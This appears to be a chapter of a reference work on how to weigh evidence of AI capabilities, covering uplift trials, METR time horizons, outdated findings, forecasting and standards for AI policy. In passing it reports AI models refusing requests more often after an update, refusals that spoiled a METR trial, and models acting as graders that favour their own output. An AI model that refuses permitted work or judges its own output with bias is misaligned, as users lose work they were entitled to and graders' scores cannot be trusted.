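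The two studies don't contradict each other, because answering a question about a procedure is different from carrying it out. The laboratory trial deserves more weight as evidence of what novices can do in a laboratory, despite its small numbers, because it measured that directly. But its result applies to the models of mid-2025 and to people who had four hours of training in using them.

Zhang also reports that the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. The novices were either failing to get the best answers out of the models or overruling them. An uplift study measures both how good a model is and how well people use it, so a more practised group could have got different results from the same model.

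### Forty testers and one network

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a controlled study of penetration testing, or authorised hacking. They matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and chose at random which member of each pair could use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. Those with AI used Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Security experts scored each confirmed finding by severity.

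| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Found weaknesses on internal machines | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI got the higher score. If AI made no difference, a result at least that lopsided in favor of the AI users would occur in about one in 5,000 such studies. Forty people were enough to show an effect here, while 153 were too few in the biology laboratory. Whether a study can detect an effect depends on how large the effect is and how often anybody succeeds, as well as how many people take part.

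The best tester worked without AI. That person could have truthfully posted about outscoring 20 people who had an AI agent, and the post would have misled readers about the average. The people without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the AI group found, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

Yu and colleagues also let the AI system attack the network by itself. It scored 76, above the average for the 20 testers who used it, but it never got into the internal machines that 13 of those testers reached. This was a single run, so another might have gone differently.

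The AI users scored higher, but they also made 505 attempts against machines or networks they had no permission to test, compared with 8 by the other group. The scores didn't account for these attempts. Four people made 87% of the 505, but such attempts were also much more common among the remaining AI users than in the other group. In paid work, a tester who does this could break something the client depends on or commit a crime. A client would want to know about it before deciding that AI had more than doubled the value of a test.

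### Problems with the method

A drug trial can give the control group a placebo, but participants in an AI trial can tell whether they have been given AI. The social scientists almost certainly knew what was on offer. MIT published a recruitment notice for what appears to be the same trial, saying that half of the participants would get Claude Code and that it could "automate tedious research tasks". People who have just received an exciting tool may work harder for a while, and people who have missed out may put in less effort. Either would make AI look more useful than it is. Hong and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by not telling the staff who assessed the samples which group each sample came from, but the participants still knew which group they were in.

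*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy institute RAND, reports interviews with 16 experts who had run uplift studies. The experts saw blinding as one of many difficulties. Several of the others tend to make AI look less useful.

One problem is that people in the control group can cheat by using AI. Patients given a placebo in a drug trial usually can't get the real drug, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites on the participants' computers, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still admitted to occasional use. Each person who cheats makes the two groups more alike, which shrinks the measured effect.

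Researchers also have to decide what "without AI" should mean. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 95% had used AI tools for it in the previous year. Comparing testers with and without AI is a sound way to measure what AI contributes, but not many security companies are still choosing between the two. They are more likely to be deciding whether to pay for a better model.

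Most studies are short, so they can miss gains that come with practice. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice at AI might show little uplift today and considerably more after six months of practice. Detecting that gain takes a trial longer than an afternoon, but the model may change during a longer trial. Another expert described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. In the biology trial, participants with AI gained access to new models in the seventh and eighth weeks, so Hong and colleagues measured the effect of a changing set of tools.

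Participants in uplift studies are often stand-ins for the people researchers want to learn about. One research team wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Researchers who want to know what AI would do for a skilled criminal have no way to recruit one, so they use students or professionals with quite different motives. Researchers also have to pick one route to a harmful goal to test. As one expert pointed out, a study that finds no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

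Some studies also go unpublished. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, nine had been published and four were under review, but the researchers didn't expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Those reasons may be good, but the public still sees an incomplete set of results, as it does with anecdotes. The studies that find AI most useful for something dangerous are probably among the hardest to publish.

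Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial of that size can easily detect an effect as large as the one Yu and colleagues found, but it is often too small to detect a gain of 10% or 20%, which could be worth millions to a large company. Estimates from small trials also vary widely by chance, so those that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect.

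Larger samples wouldn't reveal outcomes that a study doesn't measure. Anthropic's engineers and researchers said in a survey that 27% of their AI-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. A trial that gives both groups the same tasks would miss this extra work. Anthropic's trial with social scientists did better by counting new projects, where it found its clearest gain. But some of the extra work is merely nice to have, so a trial that counted all of it at full value would overstate the gain.

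A study that records only how quickly developers finish can miss a loss of comprehension. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it to get explanations instead of handing over the work. Their employer might not notice the loss either until one of them had to fix the code without help.

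## Whether anecdotes run ahead of formal measurement

The laboratory trial with novices used the AI models of mid-2025, and by the time its results appeared, the participants could have opened a better model on their phones. Delays like this are the basis of a common argument for trusting practitioners:

1. AI capability changes fast.
2. Formal studies report late, so they describe models that people have already replaced.
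3. Practitioners use new models before researchers have studied them.
4. Practitioners' reports are therefore the earliest signal of what AI can do.

An early report is a useful signal only if practitioners would have reported something else had the models not improved. People rarely state this premise, and it may not hold when the number of users is growing fast, because success stories can then multiply even if the models stay the same.

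### Fast models and slow journals

AI is improving very quickly, at least at writing software. METR tracks this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

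The rate of growth holds up well under a different analysis. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as its exact length, which ignores failed attempts and the fact that the lengths of tasks nobody finished are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for these uncertainties, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The true doubling time could still be different if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which remains untested.

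Journals are slow to publish evaluations of language models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications, mostly journal articles, that evaluated them. The median model was 474 days old when the publication appeared online.

| Year of publication | Median age of the model | Share of publications with a model at least a year old |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 15.8% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 76.1% |
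| 2025 | 557 days | 66.4% |
| 2026 | 531 days | 68.7% |

The 2023 figure is low partly because ChatGPT had been public for only a month when that year began, so few models were old enough to be out of date. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a leading model from 474 days ago has about a twentieth of the time horizon of a leading model today.

*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives an example from the journal PLOS One. A paper published there in April 2026 concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions, but the AI it tested was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner thinks the study was well designed, and the paper acknowledges the limitation. Still, someone who read only the conclusion would think it applied to the models of 2026.

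Some of the lag comes from researchers' choice of model, not from the journals. Preprints cover newer models than journal articles do, with a median model age in 2024 of 226 days against 504. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old. The audit doesn't recommend discarding old studies. A study of a 2024 model can still be the best evidence about that model, but problems arise when it draws a present-tense conclusion about "AI".

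Benchmark results can be available within weeks of a model's release. METR had an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month the model was released. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that some measurements take longer and that METR may skip some models.

Even a randomised comparison can be fairly quick. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, randomly assigned each participant to work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight working hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, which means they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had some AI, the design avoided the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. METR published the result less than six months after Fable 5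 came out, but Fable 5.2 had already replaced that model.

Practitioners aren't always the first to try a new model, since employees of AI companies use it before anyone else and outside evaluators sometimes get early access. Their main advantage is that so many of them try it on jobs that no benchmark covers. The maintainers of curl, for example, noticed the improvement in AI-assisted security reports in spring 2026 as it happened, without waiting for a study.

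### Findings that expired

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly published results go out of date. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted trend lines to estimate how much of each original effect remained on September 30, 2026, and called a finding expired if a fifth or less was left.

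By that standard, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted, and three had become stronger. One expired finding, from 2023, was that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation.

Most of the findings that no longer hold described things that models couldn't do, such as counting the letters in a word or finding a fact in the middle of a long document. A person who relies on old studies will therefore tend to underestimate current models. Findings about preferences and judgement lasted better. For example, models used as graders still favour their own output, and this effect has grown.

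The 44% is probably too high for AI research in general. Surprising failures attract citations, and better models often overturn findings of failure. If a study showed in 2024 that a model could do something, newer models can most likely still do it. Developers may also train their models to avoid famous failures, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", so these would disappear sooner than obscure ones.

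The re-test supports the premise that studies go out of date, but it doesn't show that anecdotes were accurate in the meantime. Anecdotes also go out of date. Someone who posted in 2023 that ChatGPT had made up her references was right, but her post is now as outdated as the 55% figure.

### Forecasters who expected too little

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. A month later, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her prediction already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by December.

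The new measurement was very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original measure had mostly taken people eight hours or less. Cotra therefore also looked at individual results. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. These last two examples were closer to anecdotes than to studies, and they suggested that the agents were better than their measured time horizon implied.

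It is harder to say which of her forecasts was better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports an extrapolation of METR's older measure that gives 26.7 hours on September 1 at an 80% success rate. The horizon at 50% must be longer, so on that scale her January forecast was already too low four months before its deadline. But on METR's new, harder tasks, the best public models reached 27 hours in November, close to her January figure and far below 100. The browser and the compiler pointed in the right direction, but anyone who based a number on them could have overshot by a factor of almost four.

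In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

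| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| A time horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
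| AI solves an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

People who dismissed optimistic reports as hype did badly on all of these but well on the wider economy, where most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, compared with an actual score of 40.7%. Forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on simple computer tasks and by 20 on Cybench, a hacking benchmark.

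None of this shows that forecasters should have listened to practitioners, because nobody scored the practitioners. Todd attributes many of his own mistakes to how he used benchmarks. In early 2025, scores had been rising faster for about a year, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He would have done better to trust the new trend. Company leaders may have done well because their staff told them what unreleased models could do, but they could also see internal test results.

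### The reports that people remember

Nobody appears to have checked a complete set of anecdotes about AI against later evidence. People who say that practitioners notice capability gains early usually point to a few reports that were later confirmed. Suppose practitioners make 100 bold claims in the spring, and by autumn 20 have proved right, 30 have proved wrong and everyone has forgotten the other 50. Someone looking back for early warnings will find the 20 that proved right. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by collecting only the 30 that proved wrong, a prominent example being the claim that GPT-5 had solved Erdős problems.

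Practitioners can also be right that AI is improving and wrong about how much. The 12x estimate from Anthropic's staff polls was in the right direction but far above the company's overall pace.

Formal measurements have this problem too. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust, but the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than other skilled people. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate of doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, so the error would affect estimates of what a model can do today more than forecasts of when a milestone will be reached.

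It is also unclear how much harder a longer task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour, but above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. A tenfold increase in task length therefore added much less difficulty from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

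### Work that produces good stories

METR's November update also covered work that calls for judgement, where models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

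Other evidence shows a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, although two of them lead its index of benchmark scores.

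OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares agents' benchmark results with their performance on real research tasks from employees, and the agents do worse on the real tasks. Naam calculates that at 80% success, the time horizons that benchmarks suggest are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's internal measurement was about 12 minutes.

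Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which could matter a lot at an 80% success threshold. If 15% of the tasks employees set were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its time horizon would look very short even if it was good at every feasible task. But employees do set unclear and impossible tasks, so a company still needs to know how agents cope with them.

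Most anecdotes come from checkable work, because it gives people a result to post. If a manager uses AI to choose between two research projects, she may not find out for a year whether it chose well, and even then she won't have a result she can show in a screenshot.

Anecdotes can make progress look faster than it is if people post more often about successes they can check. Suppose people give AI 1,000 checkable jobs and 1,000 judgement calls each year. Its success rate rises from 20% to 80% on the checkable jobs, but only from 20% to 30% on the judgement calls. If one in ten checkable successes leads to a post, and one in a hundred successful judgement calls does, the number of posts rises from 22 to 83, of which 80 are about checkable work. Posts nearly quadruple, while successes rise by a factor of 2.75 overall and only 1.5 for judgement calls.

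Practitioner anecdotes could be most useful where formal measurement is weakest. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish, and the opinions of experienced managers may remain the best available evidence for years. But managers are less likely to post about that work, and readers have fewer ways to check their claims when they do.

### Direction, speed and scale

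In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't deny what models can demonstrably do. But she doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly surpass people at nearly everything and transform the world within a few years. Such extreme changes are rare, so she wants strong evidence before she expects one.

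Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven or less powerful than enthusiasts expect, not that enthusiasts are wrong about its direction. He also admits that none of these arguments is conclusive, so sceptics have to take seriously the possibility that the enthusiasts are right.

A programmer's surprise at a new agent can be good evidence that agents have improved without being good evidence that they will replace her team by next summer. But cautious forecasts can also be wrong. In a 2022 tournament that Williams cites, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it earned one in July of that year.

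### Scoring every report

Researchers could test whether anecdotes run ahead of measurement. They would begin by choosing, say, 300 programmers, security researchers and scientists, and saving every public report these people make about AI over the next six months, including reports of failures. They would have to save each report immediately, because people delete embarrassing posts. Choosing the people beforehand would prevent anyone from later selecting only the reports that came true.

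Next, the researchers would turn each report into a prediction with a date. "An agent rebuilt our billing system in an afternoon" might become "By June 1, this model will rebuild at least five of ten billing systems of similar size, with under two hours of human help each, and the new invoices will match the old ones." Two people should write each prediction separately, without knowing how popular the post was. If their versions differ greatly, the report was probably too vague to count as a signal. Setting the criteria in advance would also answer Lampa's complaint that people adjust their expectations to fit a result.

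The scoring has precedents. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts to be graded next year, including one that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without a new model. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten predictions about specific tasks, five with a probability of about 80% and five with about 20%. One is that AI, without special training, will match an average ten-year-old at Pokémon or another game of similar difficulty. In both cases, though, forecasters chose what to predict, whereas the test needs predictions based on whatever practitioners happened to report.

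The scorers would count every prediction, including those they couldn't resolve, because dropping those might remove most of the reports about judgement and leave the ones about code. They would record whether each report was right about the direction, how far off its numbers were, and how many weeks it came before the first formal result. With 200 predictions and a 60% success rate, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, and wider in practice because many reports would concern the same few models.

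A high success rate wouldn't show that anecdotes run ahead of formal measurement, since forecasters might have made the same predictions from benchmarks alone. The researchers could therefore assign forecasters at random to two groups. One would see only the benchmarks and studies available on the day of each report, and the other would also see the reports. Both would give probabilities for the same list of predictions. The Brier score is a standard way to compare them. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to something that happened would score 0.09, and one who gave it 40% would score 0.36.

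Checking the predictions would cost far more than collecting them, because researchers would have to find ten billing systems and run the agent on each before the model's developer withdrew it. They could save money by checking a random sample, chosen without regard to which predictions seemed likely to come true. The reports would have provided a real early signal if forecasters who saw them did clearly better than those who did not. If seeing the reports made no difference, they might still have come before formal measurements, but forecasters could have ignored them without losing accuracy.

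## Evidence standards for forecasting and policy

Nobody has yet tested whether forecasters do better when they see practitioner reports, so anyone who uses the reports now has to choose a standard of evidence. The checklist, table of weights and forecasting procedure in this section are this reference's own untested synthesis of the cases in earlier sections and published reporting standards.

### Eight facts to put in a report

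A practitioner could make her post far more useful by adding eight facts, most of which she already knows.

| Fact | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Attempts and failures | How many jobs of this kind the AI tried, how many worked, and how many people gave up on |
| Model version | The exact model, the software around it, and the date |
| Human hours and expertise | Who chose the job, wrote the instructions, corrected the AI and checked the result, and how long all this took |
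| Cost | The bill for every attempt, including the failures |
| Baseline | What the comparison is with, and whether anyone measured it or only guessed |
| Checkable output | Any code, proof or data that other people can test |
| Who verified it | Who checked the result, and how |
| Financial interest | Any payment, free access, shares or job that could influence the report |

The head of engineering with the billing system might then write that the agent tried to rebuild three systems and succeeded only with billing. She would name the model and say that the three attempts cost $900 in total. She would add that a senior engineer spent 100 hours preparing the billing job and checking the result, and that the company's auditor compared 5,000 old and new invoices and found 20 that differed. She would also give her guess that a rebuild by hand would have taken 1,000 hours, and say that she has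 no stake in the vendor.

Fewer people would share this version, but readers could ask about its details, such as the 20 invoices or the two systems that failed.

Government institutes already ask professional evaluators for much of this. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of such institutes, says evaluators should at minimum state a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. They should also say whether a result describes a user who asks a question once or one who asks it in hundreds of ways.

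The guidance recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the interval for its score is 74% to 89%. By the same method, one success in three attempts gives an interval of about 6% to 79%, so even the fuller billing post is weak evidence about the success rate.

Some facts have to stay private. A security researcher shouldn't publish a working attack on unpatched software, but she can say what she left out and who has seen it.

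### How much weight each kind of report deserves

The ratings below are rough judgements of likelihood ratios. "Strong" means a ratio above 10, "moderate" means 3 to 10, "weak" means less than 3, and "almost none" means close to 1.

| Kind of report | Existence | Frequency | Uplift | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post with no details | Weak | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| A post with all eight facts | Moderate | Weak, or moderate if it reports several successes | Weak | Weak |
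| An output that outsiders have tested | Strong | Almost none | Almost none | Weak, or moderate if many capable people had failed with older models |
| Results for every job on a list made in advance | Strong | Strong for similar jobs | Weak | Weak |
| A person's own estimate of time saved | Weak | Almost none | Weak | Weak |
| Old and new models given the same jobs, budget and human help | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Strong |
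| A randomised trial with and without AI | Moderate | Moderate | Strong for similar people, jobs and models | Almost none until someone repeats it |

An output can prove that something happened and still be nearly useless as evidence for the other three claims. Anyone can run the attack on HAWK, for example, but they can't learn from it how many other cryptographic schemes Claude failed to break.

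A randomised trial is poor evidence of a trend because it usually tests AI at only one time. A repeat of METR's 2025 trial with newer tools could have shown a trend, but too many programmers withheld tasks from it for the comparison to be reliable.

The ratings apply only if the study is competent and the reporter is honest. A trial with few successes, such as the laboratory study of novices (nine among 153 people), can be weak evidence even about uplift.

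### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster can get more out of the same reports by doing four things:

1. Write down in advance which report would change her mind, and by how much.
2. Work out what she would conclude if no such report appeared.
3. Count the separate events behind the reports that do appear.
4. Update the existence, frequency and uplift claims separately.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether coding agents can rebuild a mid-sized company's billing system. On June 1, she assigns a 70% probability that they can't, 20% that they succeed with about one system in 1,000, and 10% that they succeed with about one in ten. She therefore assigns a 30% probability that agents can rebuild at least some of these systems.

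She decides that she would be impressed by a report from a company that let an outsider compare its old and new invoices. She thinks such a report has a 60% chance of appearing by September 1 if agents can do the job, and a 5% chance if they can't. In the second case the report would be mistaken, perhaps because an engineer did more of the work than anyone admitted. The likelihood ratio is 12, so the report would raise her probability that agents can do the job from 30% to 84%.

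Hearing no such report by September would also be evidence. The chance of that is 40% if agents can do the job and 95% if they can't, so it would lower her probability that they can from 30% to 15%. If the absence of a report shouldn't lower her probability at all, a report shouldn't raise it either, because the report would be equally likely in both cases.

By September she has seen 12 posts and articles, but they cover only two events. Ten are about one company, which published an invoice comparison, and two are about another, which gave no details. She judges a claim without details to be twice as likely if agents can do the job as if they can't, so the second company's claim raises her estimate from 84% to 91%. If she had treated all 12 items as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, she would have ended up above 99.9%.

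She should trust the 5% chance of a mistaken report least of all her figures. If that chance were really 20%, her estimate should be 72% instead of 91%. A careful outside check is valuable because it reduces that chance.

Her probability that agents succeed with one system in ten also rises, from 10% to 30%, but only because she has nearly ruled out that they can't do the job. She assumed the reports were equally likely at both success rates because so many companies were trying, so she still considers the lower rate twice as likely as the higher one.

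Now suppose the first company reveals that it tried 11 systems and that only billing worked. This slightly favours the lower rate, even though one success in 11 looks like good evidence for the higher one. She heard about this company only because it had a success to report, so the relevant comparison is with companies that had at least one success in 11 attempts. At the lower rate, 99% of those companies would have exactly one success, compared with 56% at the higher rate. Her probability for the higher rate therefore falls from 30% to about 20%.

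If two of the 11 had worked, the evidence would favour the higher rate by about 60 to 1, and she would be roughly 90% confident in it. One success was enough to get the company into her feed, so a second would be much more informative. The true ratio would be lower than 60 to 1, because systems at one company resemble each other, so the attempts aren't fully independent.

To estimate uplift, a forecaster needs to know how much time failed attempts take. Suppose a rebuild takes 1,000 hours by hand, and each attempt with an agent takes engineers 100 hours to prepare and check. If the agent succeeds one time in ten and engineers do the job by hand when it fails, the average is 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,000 hours. Even a forecaster who is certain of the 10% success rate should therefore expect no gain. The company would need a 60% success rate to halve its hours.

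She leaves the trend claim alone, since nobody has tried last year's agent on the same systems.

All these probabilities are guesses, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones. Writing them down still helps the forecaster see which guess matters most and stops her from changing the standard after reading an exciting post.

### When a weak report justifies a precaution

An official who protects a power grid often has to act on much less than 91% confidence. Her standard of evidence should depend on how harmful it would be to act on a false claim or ignore a true one.

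Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, and the probability of that loss without the precaution is p. On average the precaution saves p × L, so it pays when p × L is greater than C, or when

p > C/L

With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 2%. If the official thinks the loss has a 1% probability, the precaution saves 0.5 on average and costs 1, so she shouldn't take it. If a report with a likelihood ratio of about 5 raises her probability to 5%, the precaution saves 2.5 on average, so she should take it, even though she still thinks there is a 95% chance that no loss would occur without it.

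This rule uses the probability of the loss, which is usually much lower than the probability that the AI has the capability. Suppose she is 40% sure that a public model can break into a utility's network. If it can, she thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will use it successfully against her utility this year. Her probability of a loss is then 2%, exactly at the threshold. A report that makes her 80% sure of the capability raises her probability of a loss to 4%.

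The threshold probability also goes up if the precaution works only some of the time. If it prevents half of such losses, the threshold is 4% instead of 2%.

C has to include everything people give up. A utility that restricts remote access to its control systems for a month can restore it afterwards, so C is mainly a month of inconvenience. For a permanent ban on a model, C also includes everything useful people would have done with the model, and a government may find the ban hard to repeal. A report can easily justify the restriction without justifying the ban.

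By contrast, the firm that wants to halve its engineering staff would find the cuts expensive to reverse. Suppose they would save $5 million if agents can replace the engineers but lose $15 million if they can't. The firm should go ahead only if it is more than 75% sure that agents can replace them, since 15/(5 + 15) = 0.75. The billing post doesn't justify anywhere near that much confidence. The firm could first try the agent on ten real jobs, which would cost far less than a wrong decision.

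The rule is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss (L) is a million times the cost of the precaution (C), the threshold is one in a million, and nobody can tell from reading posts whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion. Almost any alarming story would seem to justify almost any precaution. Officials would do better to compare precautions with each other, including their side effects, and to favour those that also produce better evidence.

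The rule doesn't justify reacting to every alarming post either. If an official takes 100 such precautions, each against a loss with a 1% probability, she spends 100 and on average prevents one loss of 50.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI policy needs rigorous, corroborated studies rather than intuitions and anecdotes. It says results should survive scrutiny and replication, though not necessarily peer review. It objects to the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma" partly because the report refers to "impending risk" while admitting that the evidence is limited.

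The essay's best argument is about what it calls evidence mismatch, which means using evidence for one claim as if it supported another. Its example is people who use METR's measurements of software tasks to predict progress in every field. People often make the same mistake with anecdotes, such as when they use a verified proof to predict what will happen to office jobs.

The essay also argues that money spent on uncertain AI risks could instead go to something with a known benefit. That is a good reason to count the lost opportunity as part of C, but it doesn't show that the known benefit is larger. A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that having better evidence for an option doesn't make it the better option. The commenter accepted that people should lower very uncertain estimates, but said that AI policies could still be the better choice after that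 adjustment.

The essay accepts cheap preparation for hypothetical AI threats as part of general planning for emergencies, which Finland calls *huoltovarmuus*. It applies its high standard of evidence only to drastic measures aimed specifically at AI. In practice, this is close to the cost-of-error rule.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In their view, the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks.

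*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in *Science* the same year, puts more emphasis on the value of evidence. It argues that scientific understanding should guide policy in place of hype, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The two papers therefore agree on much. They differ mainly in which danger they stress, and neither argues that governments should simply wait.

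A high standard of evidence works badly when the company under scrutiny controls the evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A regulator who had waited for published proof would have rewarded Merck for hiding it. A low standard benefits whoever tells the most frightening story, including companies that want their models to sound powerful.

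Rules that require disclosure avoid much of this conflict. For example, a government could require developers to publish the number of attempts behind any capability they advertise. This would take little work, because developers can usually count their own runs. The rule would be useful whether the capability is real or exaggerated, so the government wouldn't have to decide which is more likely before adopting it. The rule could still create too much paperwork, and developers could define an "attempt" to suit themselves.

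### Standards that already exist

STREAM is a standard for model reports, the documents in which developers describe their safety tests of a new model. The current version covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

Under one criterion, developers should state what result would show that their conclusion was wrong, and whether they registered this beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical developer that registered a threshold of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability, while a higher score would be weak evidence that the model has it. Forecasters do the same when they name a report in advance.

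*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with 23 of the STREAM criteria. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of them, and no report met the other seven. None included conditions that would falsify its conclusions or a full description of how testers tried to get the model's best performance. All three researchers helped write STREAM, but they asked the companies to comment on their assessments before finalizing them.

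A missing detail in a test report can hide progress. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later used its harder format, in which models had to find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have been close to the highest score that the easier format could usefully measure, so a reader of OpenAI's report could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

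STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting. As McCaslin and colleagues say, a badly flawed test can still get full marks if the developer describes it clearly. The current version also leaves out uplift trials, so it doesn't help much in judging claims that AI makes people more productive.

Researchers at RAND published preliminary recommendations in 2025 for conducting trials, from design to documentation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by a different group, builds on them and recommends that researchers keep the model version fixed during a trial.

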